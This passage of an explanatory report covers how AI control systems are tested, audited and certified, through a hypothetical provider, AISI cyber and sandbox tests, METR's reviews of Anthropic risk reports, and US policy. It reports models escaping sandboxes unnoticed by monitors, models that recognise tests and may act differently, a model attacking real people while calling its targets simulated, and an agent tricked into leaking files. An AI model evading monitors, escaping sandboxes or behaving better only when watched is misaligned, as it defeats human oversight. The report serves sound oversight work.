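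At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still expect about 10 successes. To lower the upper bound on that rate to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, which is practical only with automated attacks.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, like throws of a die. Attackers break this assumption when they build on attempts that came close, so the 301st attempt may have a far better chance than the first. Once a method works, it usually keeps working until someone repairs the filter, and other people can copy it. Testers also break the assumption if they reword one idea 300 times, and the assessor then learns little more than from a single attempt. The 1% bound holds only for attackers who draw at random from the same kinds of attempt that the testers made.

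The effort needed for a first success is often a better measure than a pass-or-fail verdict. Suppose five equally skilled teams each get 40 hours to attack Larkfield's filter. Three succeed, after 6, 14 and 31 hours, and two run out of time. A pass-or-fail report would record only a failure. The times show that the median team needed 31 hours, however long the last two would have taken. The fastest time also matters because Larkfield will face many attackers, and the quickest of a hundred would probably need less than six hours. When AISI and FAR.AI tested safeguards, they reported effort in hours and dollars respectively, which is more informative than a verdict.

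Partial progress can also be worth reporting. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in only 3 of 10 attempts but completed 22 steps on average, so many of the failed attempts got far.

About a month after the model's launch, AISI tested a later version of the same model (a newer checkpoint). Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, though the result on the second network also suggests improvement. If a report named only "Mythos Preview", readers couldn't be sure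 which version it described.

A success rate also depends on which attempts the testers count. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models had stayed below 15%. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

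An assessor should use the 45% to judge the sandbox and the monitor, because a refusal tests neither. The 16% is closer to how often this model would escape if someone told it to. Neither figure measures how often it would try without being asked. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which is a reason to test a control at several levels of difficulty.

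### The UK's hardest simulated network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test that AISI ran on both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Zero Energy is a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

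The network has separate Windows systems for the company's offices, its administrators and its research. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that looks for attacks on each machine. AISI planted a weak path for the model to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and tried to gain administrator control of the research systems without help.

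| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short one other run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The runs with GPT-6.2 Astra took place over four days in November, starting on the 10th, and used a version that predated the public release.

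Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate, despite the small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have had only about a 5% chance of succeeding every time, so the real rate is probably higher, at least on this network and from this starting point.

A configuration mistake gave the models an easier starting point than AISI had intended, because they could reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The test therefore shows what the models can do once they have some access, but not whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

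Other conditions favoured the attacker. No security staff watched the network, and according to Help Net Security, AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. The software updates dated from before September 2026. On the other hand, the models had no internet access. AISI regards their results as a minimum and expects that a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

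None of this measures OpenAI's safeguards, because AISI had disabled them. The same model would have got the same score whether its provider had excellent filters or none. To learn whether a customer could get this help from OpenAI, testers would have to repeat the exercise through an ordinary account with every safeguard on, and report how long they needed to get past them.

The result matters more for the third target, the company itself. The NCSC expects freely downloadable models will probably reach comparable ability during 2027, and attackers can run those without any provider's filters. Larkfield's threat model for its own network should therefore include an attacker who can buy this much skill for a few hundred dollars. However, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy technology chief warned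 against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI built the test and was still wrong, so a certificate shouldn't rest on a forecast of what next year's models can't do. A model may also get better at cyberattacks without its provider intending it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI considers this growing skill partly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. Larkfield should therefore repeat its cyber tests for every new model, including one it trained only to write better software.

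### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. This hardly affects a test like Zero Energy, because a model can't fake the ability to take over a network, although it could hide that ability by deliberately doing badly. The problem is much greater when testers want to know how a model will choose to behave, for example whether it respects a warning or misuses a password it finds.

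凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model may not have believed that it was, or acted on the possibility, but the figure still greatly reduces what good behaviour can prove. Suppose an assessor ran 300 such trials and saw no harmful action. If the model had considered the possibility of a test in 96% of them, only 12 trials would remain in which it hadn't. With no harmful action in 12 trials, the upper bound on the rate of harmful action is about 22%, compared with 1% for all 300.

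Even in some of those 12, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can do this can probably also consider silently whether someone is testing it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

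Anthropic has looked for suspicion of being tested inside the model as well as in its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. Signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, and in 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures are compatible with AISI's 96%, which counts runs in which the thought occurred, whereas Anthropic counted those in which it seemed to influence an action. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An assessor would need to know both to correct a test result.

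OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, though models might be expected to behave better when they think someone is watching. This is possibly because of what they thought the test was for. A model that takes an exercise for a hacking contest, for example, may treat a warning as part of the game. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still be used to rank models even though they gave the wrong rates.

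A certifier should count a harmful action in a test fully against the model, even if the provider argues that the model thought nothing was real. AISI investigated this excuse after Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of its cyber evaluations. In replications of that test, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour, however, should count for less if the model suspected a test.

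Redwood Research argues that developers overstate how reliable their assessments of models' intentions are. Assessors can make these assessments more reliable by building tests from records of real work and comparing the results with behaviour in actual use, as OpenAI did. But each new model may detect flaws in a test that its predecessor missed, so a test that was realistic enough for one model may not be for the next.

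Certifying control systems is easier in this respect, because Larkfield's signature check and allow-list apply the same rules during a test as on any other day. The exception is a monitor that is itself a capable model, which might detect that a planted event is artificial and respond better than it usually would. Larkfield's staff could also recognise the testers' accounts and give them stricter filters, so the testers should open some accounts without telling the company's engineers.

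### Who assesses the red team?

When a red team fails to break a system, how much that proves depends on how good the team is. Banks and their regulators have dealt with this problem for more than a decade, and some of their arrangements would suit an AI provider.

| Scheme | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CREST | Accredits security testing companies and examines individual testers | In force |
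| CBEST | Tests of major British financial firms that imitate real attackers | In force since 2014 |
| TIBER-EU | A common European method for such tests | In force since 2018 |
| The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Makes such tests compulsory for selected financial firms | Applies since January 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming of AI systems | Still in development in 2025 |

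CREST, an international non-profit, checks a company's methods and its handling of clients' data, and uses exams to test people's practical skill. Its accreditation would be good evidence that a team can attack Larkfield's network, but much weaker evidence that the team can find a universal jailbreak, which takes different skills.

The Bank of England's CBEST and the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU use threat-led testing. Specialists first study which groups are likely to attack a particular bank, and how. A red team then imitates those groups' attacks on the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff notice and respond. Zero Energy had no defenders, so it couldn't measure that.

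DORA requires selected firms to undergo such a test at least every three years. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Testers must have proven expertise, carry professional insurance, and either hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct. At the end, the authority confirms in writing that the firm carried out the test properly. The firm doesn't pass or fail, because the purpose is to find weaknesses and repair them. A Larkfield certificate would need to add a criterion for passing, such as whether the testers managed to change the output filter or reach the model's weights.

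A finished ISO/IEC specification would help assessors plan and report AI tests in the same way, but following it wouldn't show that a particular team was good at testing. The assessor could check the team's skill directly by building a copy of Larkfield's filter with ten known weaknesses and counting how many the team finds.

Another check is to have two teams attack the real system separately. If one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the total is probably about 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8). The teams have found 14 between them, which suggests that about one remains. This estimate is likely to be too low, because skilled teams often miss the same weaknesses.

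## What can audits after release establish?

An audit after release can establish whether a company's controls worked during months of real use, because the controls will have left records by then. It can also find failures that the company's own staff missed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised one of its past ratings of chemical and biological risk as a result. If Larkfield's auditors compared the filters the company promised with the ones it was running every quarter, they would probably find such a gap within about three months.

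### Auditing six months of alerts

Larkfield promises that a trained person judges every serious alert from its monitor and stops the activity if it is dangerous. An audit checks this promise by examining real cases rather than the invented ones used in planted events.

The auditors and Larkfield first agree on the period, January to June, and on what counts as a wrong judgement. The auditors then need a complete list of the serious alerts, 400 in this example. They should take it from the monitor, since the reviewers' case files would leave out any alert that nobody opened. An incomplete list can spoil even a very large search. This happened in Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models, which relied on AI agents to find the transcripts.

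A program can check whether someone opened each of the 400 alerts in time, but an expert has to read the exchange to decide whether the reviewer judged it correctly. If that takes half a day per alert, the auditors have time to review only a sample.

Suppose reviewers wrongly dismissed 8 of the 400 alerts. A random sample of 25 has a 375 in 400 chance of missing each of those 8, so the chance that it misses all of them is about 0.9375 to the power of 8, or roughly 60%. The auditors would therefore report finding no failures more often than not.

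Auditors would have to read about 125 of the 400 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the misjudged ones. If they read 25 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that reviewers misjudged no more than about 43 of the 400, or 11%. The audit report should give that upper limit, because readers will take "no exceptions found" to mean that the error rate is much lower.

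Auditors are more likely to find mistakes if they sample more heavily where they expect them. Suppose 40 of the 400 alerts came at night, when one tired person was on duty, and 6 of the 8 mistakes were among them. If the auditors take 15 of their 25 alerts from the night shift and 10 from the day, the chance of missing every mistake falls from 60% to about 4%. If all 8 mistakes happened during the day instead, the same sample has about an 80% chance of missing them all. The auditors also can't treat the failure rate in this sample as the rate for all 400 alerts, because the sample over-represents night alerts.

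Interviews help auditors decide where to look. The auditors speak to reviewers one at a time, without managers. They might ask each reviewer to describe the last alert they weren't sure about, and can then compare the answer with the record. A reviewer may also mention something that no log contains, for example that the night shift closes alerts from one noisy tool without reading them. People forget things and protect colleagues, so the auditors would then read a batch of alerts from that tool.

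The auditors also repeat some of Larkfield's tests. Suppose Larkfield recorded that its output filter caught 97% of 1,000 dangerous answers. The auditors run the same version on the same answers and should get almost the same result. If they don't, either the record is wrong or Larkfield tested a different version. They ask for the log of every run, in case Larkfield ran the test five times and reported only the best result.

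The auditors then try 1,000 new answers, and the filter catches only 89%. The new set may be harder, or Larkfield may have trained the filter on the old one. To find out, the auditors can run both sets through another company's filter that was trained on neither. If that filter catches the same share of each set, the sets are equally hard, and Larkfield's filter was probably trained on the old one.

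Each finding should state what failed, how often and why, and who will repair it by when. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the company a chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. The board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

Confirming that a fix has worked can take months. Suppose Larkfield retrains its reviewers, and the auditors find that they judged the next 25 alerts correctly. If the training had no effect and reviewers still misjudged 2% of alerts, they would get 25 in a row right about 60% of the time. The auditors need about 150 correct judgements in a row before they can be 95% confident that the error rate has fallen below 2%. At Larkfield's usual volume of alerts, that takes more than two months.

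### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit function checks a company's controls on a permanent basis, whereas outside auditors leave when their contract ends. It reports directly to the board so that the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. Banks and listed companies normally have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a frontier AI provider could organise its own.

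Audits after release can examine models, the systems around them, or governance. Findings about models become outdated fastest because attackers keep inventing new methods. Findings about logging, access control and monitoring last longer, and auditors with ordinary IT experience can do much of the work. Governance audits cost least and their findings last longest, but those findings can be badly misleading. The credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and rules for handling incidents before its 2017 breach, yet it failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited.

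Two of the three ways Larkfield could staff the function are to use its own employees or hire an outside firm. Employees know the systems and can work within the company's existing security, but outsiders may see the result as the company auditing itself. Employees from the safety team may also have to audit controls they recently designed. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows the company less well and needs Larkfield to send sensitive data outside the company. It may also have a conflict of interest if it sells Larkfield advice or tools.

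Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement in which an employee, the chief audit executive, decides what to audit and brings in outside specialists where the company lacks the skill. This requires extra coordination, and everyone has to know who is responsible for each finding. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, went from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

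The next choice is how often to audit each control. The examples in this table apply the paper's options to Larkfield.

| Frequency | What it suits at Larkfield | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Rules on who may overrule a failed safety test | Findings can be out of date months before the next audit |
| Quarterly or twice a year | A filter that staff retrain often, or a control that recently failed | Engineers spend much of their time answering auditors |
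| Unscheduled, within six to eight weeks | A new kind of attack or an unexpected incident | The review gives only limited assurance |
| Continuous | Approvals for changes, which a program can compare with the live settings | It is expensive to build, and someone has to check the program |

Even the unscheduled review is slow for this industry. Major models appear about every 110 days, by the paper's count, so a review of six to eight weeks takes up around half the time between releases.

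An audit plan can also become outdated. Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess a company's risks at least once a year, and the guidance recommends reviewing them quarterly. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An audit plan written that summer would probably have given too little time to automated attacks.

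Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information that auditors might see. For Larkfield's two-person rule, they would work out roughly as follows.

| Information | Example | What auditors could learn | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The written policy and the organisation chart | Who is supposed to approve changes | Very little |
| Procedural | The design of the approval system | Whether the rule could work | Which steps to get around |
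| Operational | Interviews, incident records and internal test results | Whether staff follow the rule | Which people and shifts are careless |
| Technical | Code, logs and the live servers | Whether the servers enforced the rule | How to change the filter |

The most useful evidence is therefore also the most dangerous to share. Larkfield could give auditors different levels of access, have them read sensitive files in a closed room, or limit how long they have access and how much they can retrieve. In a shared function, the chief audit executive might be the only auditor to see the most sensitive material, while outside specialists rely on confirmed answers to their questions. This reduces the risk of a leak, but the specialists are best able to recognise a flaw in the code and they never see it. Larkfield would do better to let one or two of them read the code on its premises.

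An internal audit can't replace an outside certificate, because Larkfield employs the people who run it. But it can make an outside assessment cheaper, because a certifier could repeat a sample of the internal auditors' work and, if the results agree, rely on the rest.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026 shows how much an outside reviewer can conclude from a company's own account. Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report in August, covering February to July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

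Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims, which rely on different kinds of evidence:

- Claim 1 concerns ability. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", broadly the skills to cause harm undetected.
- Claims 2, 3, 4 and 8 concern the models' aims. The expected harm from known misalignment is low, for example, and severe misalignment that appears in every situation and that Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely.
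- Claims 5 and 6 concern safeguards. Monitoring, sandboxes and similar measures are likely to prevent catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment and "somewhat likely" to prevent it from the worst kind.
- Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but didn't change any conclusions.

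Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. Their agreement therefore depends mainly on the first of the eight claims.

Jurkovic and colleagues' other findings help explain why they gave the safeguards and the training less credit. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

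That last finding matters most for certification, since monitoring is one of the four control systems. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because describing what a monitor misses would help someone evade it. But the omission left the public with too favourable a picture, and a certifier who relied on the public version would have made the same mistake.

Agreement based on limited capabilities also doesn't last long. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to defeat the UK's hardest simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded. If Larkfield had six months without incident because its model couldn't do much harm, its auditors would have learned little about whether the controls could stop a more dangerous one.

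### How access changed between reviews

METR had broader access in the first review of this kind, a year earlier. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal material and written answers to questions, and it interviewed staff. Even so, Gomez and colleagues note that METR's assurance rested mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions, and that METR directly inspected little of the sensitive evidence behind them.

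The 2025 reviewers could therefore question the company's account in a way that Jurkovic and colleagues could not. For example, an interview might have shown whether the withheld monitoring failures were typical or rare.

Reviews can also improve the company's argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) questioned the reasoning in several parts of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence about its aims. METR also reviewed a revised version that Anthropic had produced by then. In May, METR found that another Anthropic report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version. A better document gives later reviewers clearer statements to check, though it doesn't make the model or its controls safer.

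In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another section of the August report. This time METR had the private version and extensive internal data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the review was part of a larger assessment for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic.

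METR had greater access in the larger assessment, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so other readers couldn't see it. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's faster progress would reveal trade secrets and help others speed up too. He was responding to concerns about the November work and did not address the October criticism of monitoring.

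McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a recipe that competitors could copy, but it applies less well to figures such as the number of planted events a monitor caught. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Every audit contract should include that right, so that readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

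Anthropic had promised some outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's by the time the October review appeared. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how models are built and deployed. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before Anthropic announced this access.

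### Certified parts in an unsafe whole

Even if Larkfield obtained a sound certificate for each of its four control systems, the service could still be unsafe. Taking the certificates as proof of a safe service would be one of the abstraction errors that *Frontier AI Auditing* warns about. Configuration drift is one source of these errors, but they can also occur on the day of the assessment.

The assessors may have examined the wrong model. Larkfield might certify the controls around the model it sells while its researchers use a more capable one with fewer restrictions. This is realistic, since Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July 2026, the date its risk report applies to, was one it used only internally. The report covers that model, but a certificate limited to public products would not have.

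Parts that are safe alone may also be dangerous together. Larkfield's agent has one tool that reads a customer's files and another that opens approved websites. The first is safe if the agent can't send anything out, and the second is safe if the agent has no access to secrets. An agent with both can be tricked into copying a customer's file into a request to a website. Two assessors who each tested one tool could both correctly report finding no leak.

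A developer may protect its product well but have weak internal security. An intruder could steal the weights or take over the account of a researcher with unfiltered access. More tests of the filter would never reveal either problem.

*Frontier AI Auditing* attributes the risk to the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and so recommends auditing the company as a whole. In its June progress report, METR (2026) similarly finds periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than assessing one model at its release. A company-wide audit costs far more and, for the same money, can examine each part less thoroughly, so certificates for individual parts would still be useful to the auditors.

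### Two safeguards that each miss 10%

Certificates for individual parts of a control system can mislead even when every number in them is right. Suppose Larkfield has an output filter and a monitor that can stop an answer, and each misses 10% of attacks. An attack succeeds only if both miss it, so the share of attacks that succeed is the filter's 10% miss rate multiplied by the fraction of those misses that the monitor also misses.

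If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, the second misses 10% of what gets past the first, and 1% of attacks succeed. If the same attacks defeat both, the second adds no protection, and 10% succeed. Each safeguard's certificate would be the same in either case.

| 1,000 attacks | Missed by the filter | Of those, also missed by the monitor | Share that succeeds |
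|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Partly shared failures | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| The same attacks defeat both | 100 | 100 | 10% |

Even a weak correlation between the two kinds of failure matters. If both miss rates are 10%, the share that succeeds is 0.01 + 0.09 × r, where r is the correlation. Increasing r from 0 to 0.2 raises that share from 1% to 2.8%.

Larkfield has reason to expect both safeguards to fail in the same cases. If staff trained both on examples from the same written rules, neither was trained on dangers the rules omit. If both check the same text, the same disguise may get an attack past both. A permission system that checks web addresses is more likely to fail independently of the filter because it doesn't interpret the text.

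Auditors can use a small test to measure how often the monitor misses attacks that also got past the filter. They collect the 100 attacks that got past the filter and send them to the monitor. If the monitor misses 50, the true share it misses is probably between 40% and 60%, and the two safeguards together are several times weaker than their certificates suggest. But the result holds only for the attacks in the test. A real attacker who gets past the filter will keep changing the attack until the monitor misses it too, so a red team also has to attack both safeguards at once.

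### Joining the findings in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lets assessors combine findings about parts of the system, because the company has to write down how each finding supports the overall claim. Anthropic's eight claims are close to a safety case.

Suppose Larkfield claims that an outsider with $50,000 can't use its service to get useful help with a biological weapon. Part of the argument might look like this.

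| Supporting claim | Evidence | What the evidence still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The filter withstands skilled attackers for a month | Red teaming | Real attackers have no better ideas than the testers |
| Nobody can weaken the filter alone | Attacks on the approval system; a check of every recorded change | The two approvers don't conspire |
| Every answer passes through the filter | The servers' count compared with the filter's | No server is missing from the count |
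| The machines run reviewed firmware | Signed reports from the hardware | Nobody has copied the signing keys |
| The monitor notices repeated attempts | Planted events | Real attempts resemble the planted ones |

The third claim shows what the exercise adds. Certificates for the filter, firmware, update process and monitor could all omit it, because it concerns how the parts connect. Larkfield's auditors might look for it only because the argument fails without it.

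Writing the argument down also shows how doubts add up. If the auditors are 95% confident in each of the five claims and the claims are independent, they should be about 77% confident that all five are true. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap. Auditors therefore shouldn't treat their confidence in a single test as their confidence in the overall claim.

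The biggest weakness is often a missing claim. The table has no entry for theft of the weights, so every claim in it could be true while a thief runs the model without a filter. Anthropic's seventh claim, that its threat modelling is sufficient, at least makes explicit the assumption that the list of dangers is complete. But auditors cannot prove this from any sample of records. They can only try to extend the list, for example by asking several specialists to write their own before reading the company's.

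In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their models are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore recommends that outsiders spend less effort checking companies' arguments and more producing their own evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

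The objection is convincing for a claim such as "catastrophic risk is low", which the field has no settled way to measure. It is much less convincing for claims about the two-person rule or the 60-second stop, which an auditor can test and find false. A safety case for Larkfield would contain both kinds of claim, and auditors shouldn't become more confident in the first kind because they succeeded in testing the second.

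Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safeguards in detail, scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators do careful work. For Larkfield's alerts, the auditors could remove customers' details and publish how they drew the sample, how many of the 25 judgements they disagreed with, and why. A reader who thought 25 was too few could then discount the result rather than rely on the auditors' opinion.

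## What do governments and company agreements require?

No known law requires Larkfield to have its control systems certified. An Illinois law comes closest. From January 2028, it will require the largest developers to pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Six leading American companies have also promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, but they face no legal penalty for breaking the promise.

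### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers want, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways.
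2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and outside auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer is close to certification. An auditor could use it to plant events in Larkfield's monitoring and time the response. But the Accord contains no technical standard, so "as intended" can only mean as the company intended. If Larkfield plans for staff to read alerts within a week, an auditor could find a six-day delay and still report that the control works. The four layers also don't mention firmware or the checks on updates, so a company could leave both out of the audit.

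Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and creates no government certification. The Accord doesn't define which auditors count as independent, how they should test or what they must report, and companies may keep the results private. A company could argue that a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate was enough. The Accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

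On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. The statement names SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
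| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in force, and aim for a board committee to have met and reviewed compliance |

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. Even an AAL-1 audit can take months, so a board committee that meets in January will probably rely mostly on the company's own account. The auditors may start work before they know what to test against, because the companies hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. Since those standards are internal, there could be six different sets.

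The roadmaps could still be useful to a certifier. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA, they must cover controls that keep models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. If a company's roadmap also stated how quickly it would detect and stop such access, an auditor could test that promise by staging incidents.

The task force plans a procedure for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but NDTV reports that it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after the task force was created on 4 October, around the start of February 2027.

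### Government tests before release

The US government also tests some models before the public can use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers on 5 May 2026. The agreements give CAISI access to new models before release. An executive order of 2 June created a wider voluntary process, in which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

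The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the process covers. The order also directed agencies to develop classified tests for identifying and assessing these models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order states that the process does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Congress would probably have to pass a law to make early review compulsory, though agencies can set conditions for companies that sell to them.

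Early access to a model gives useful evidence about the danger its controls must contain, but it doesn't show that the controls will keep working. A month of early access could show how well Larkfield's model carries out a cyberattack, but it would reveal much less about who can change the output filter, and nothing about a change that staff make the week after release.

Outside assessors also can't easily reuse the government's criteria. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the White House had shared draft standards with the leading developers by late July, but that no public version existed at the end of the month. After the White House met with the large companies in August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller ones were unhappy. It makes sense to keep test questions secret if they would help an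 attacker, but companies need to know the pass mark to prepare for it.

The government has also gone further than the order provides for. In June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public access, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis. So a provider that declines a voluntary test might still worry about what the government could do.

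CAISI's position is also insecure. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it in 2025. Congress had not formally authorised it as of June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a later administration could change its role again.

### Binding duties in Europe and three US states

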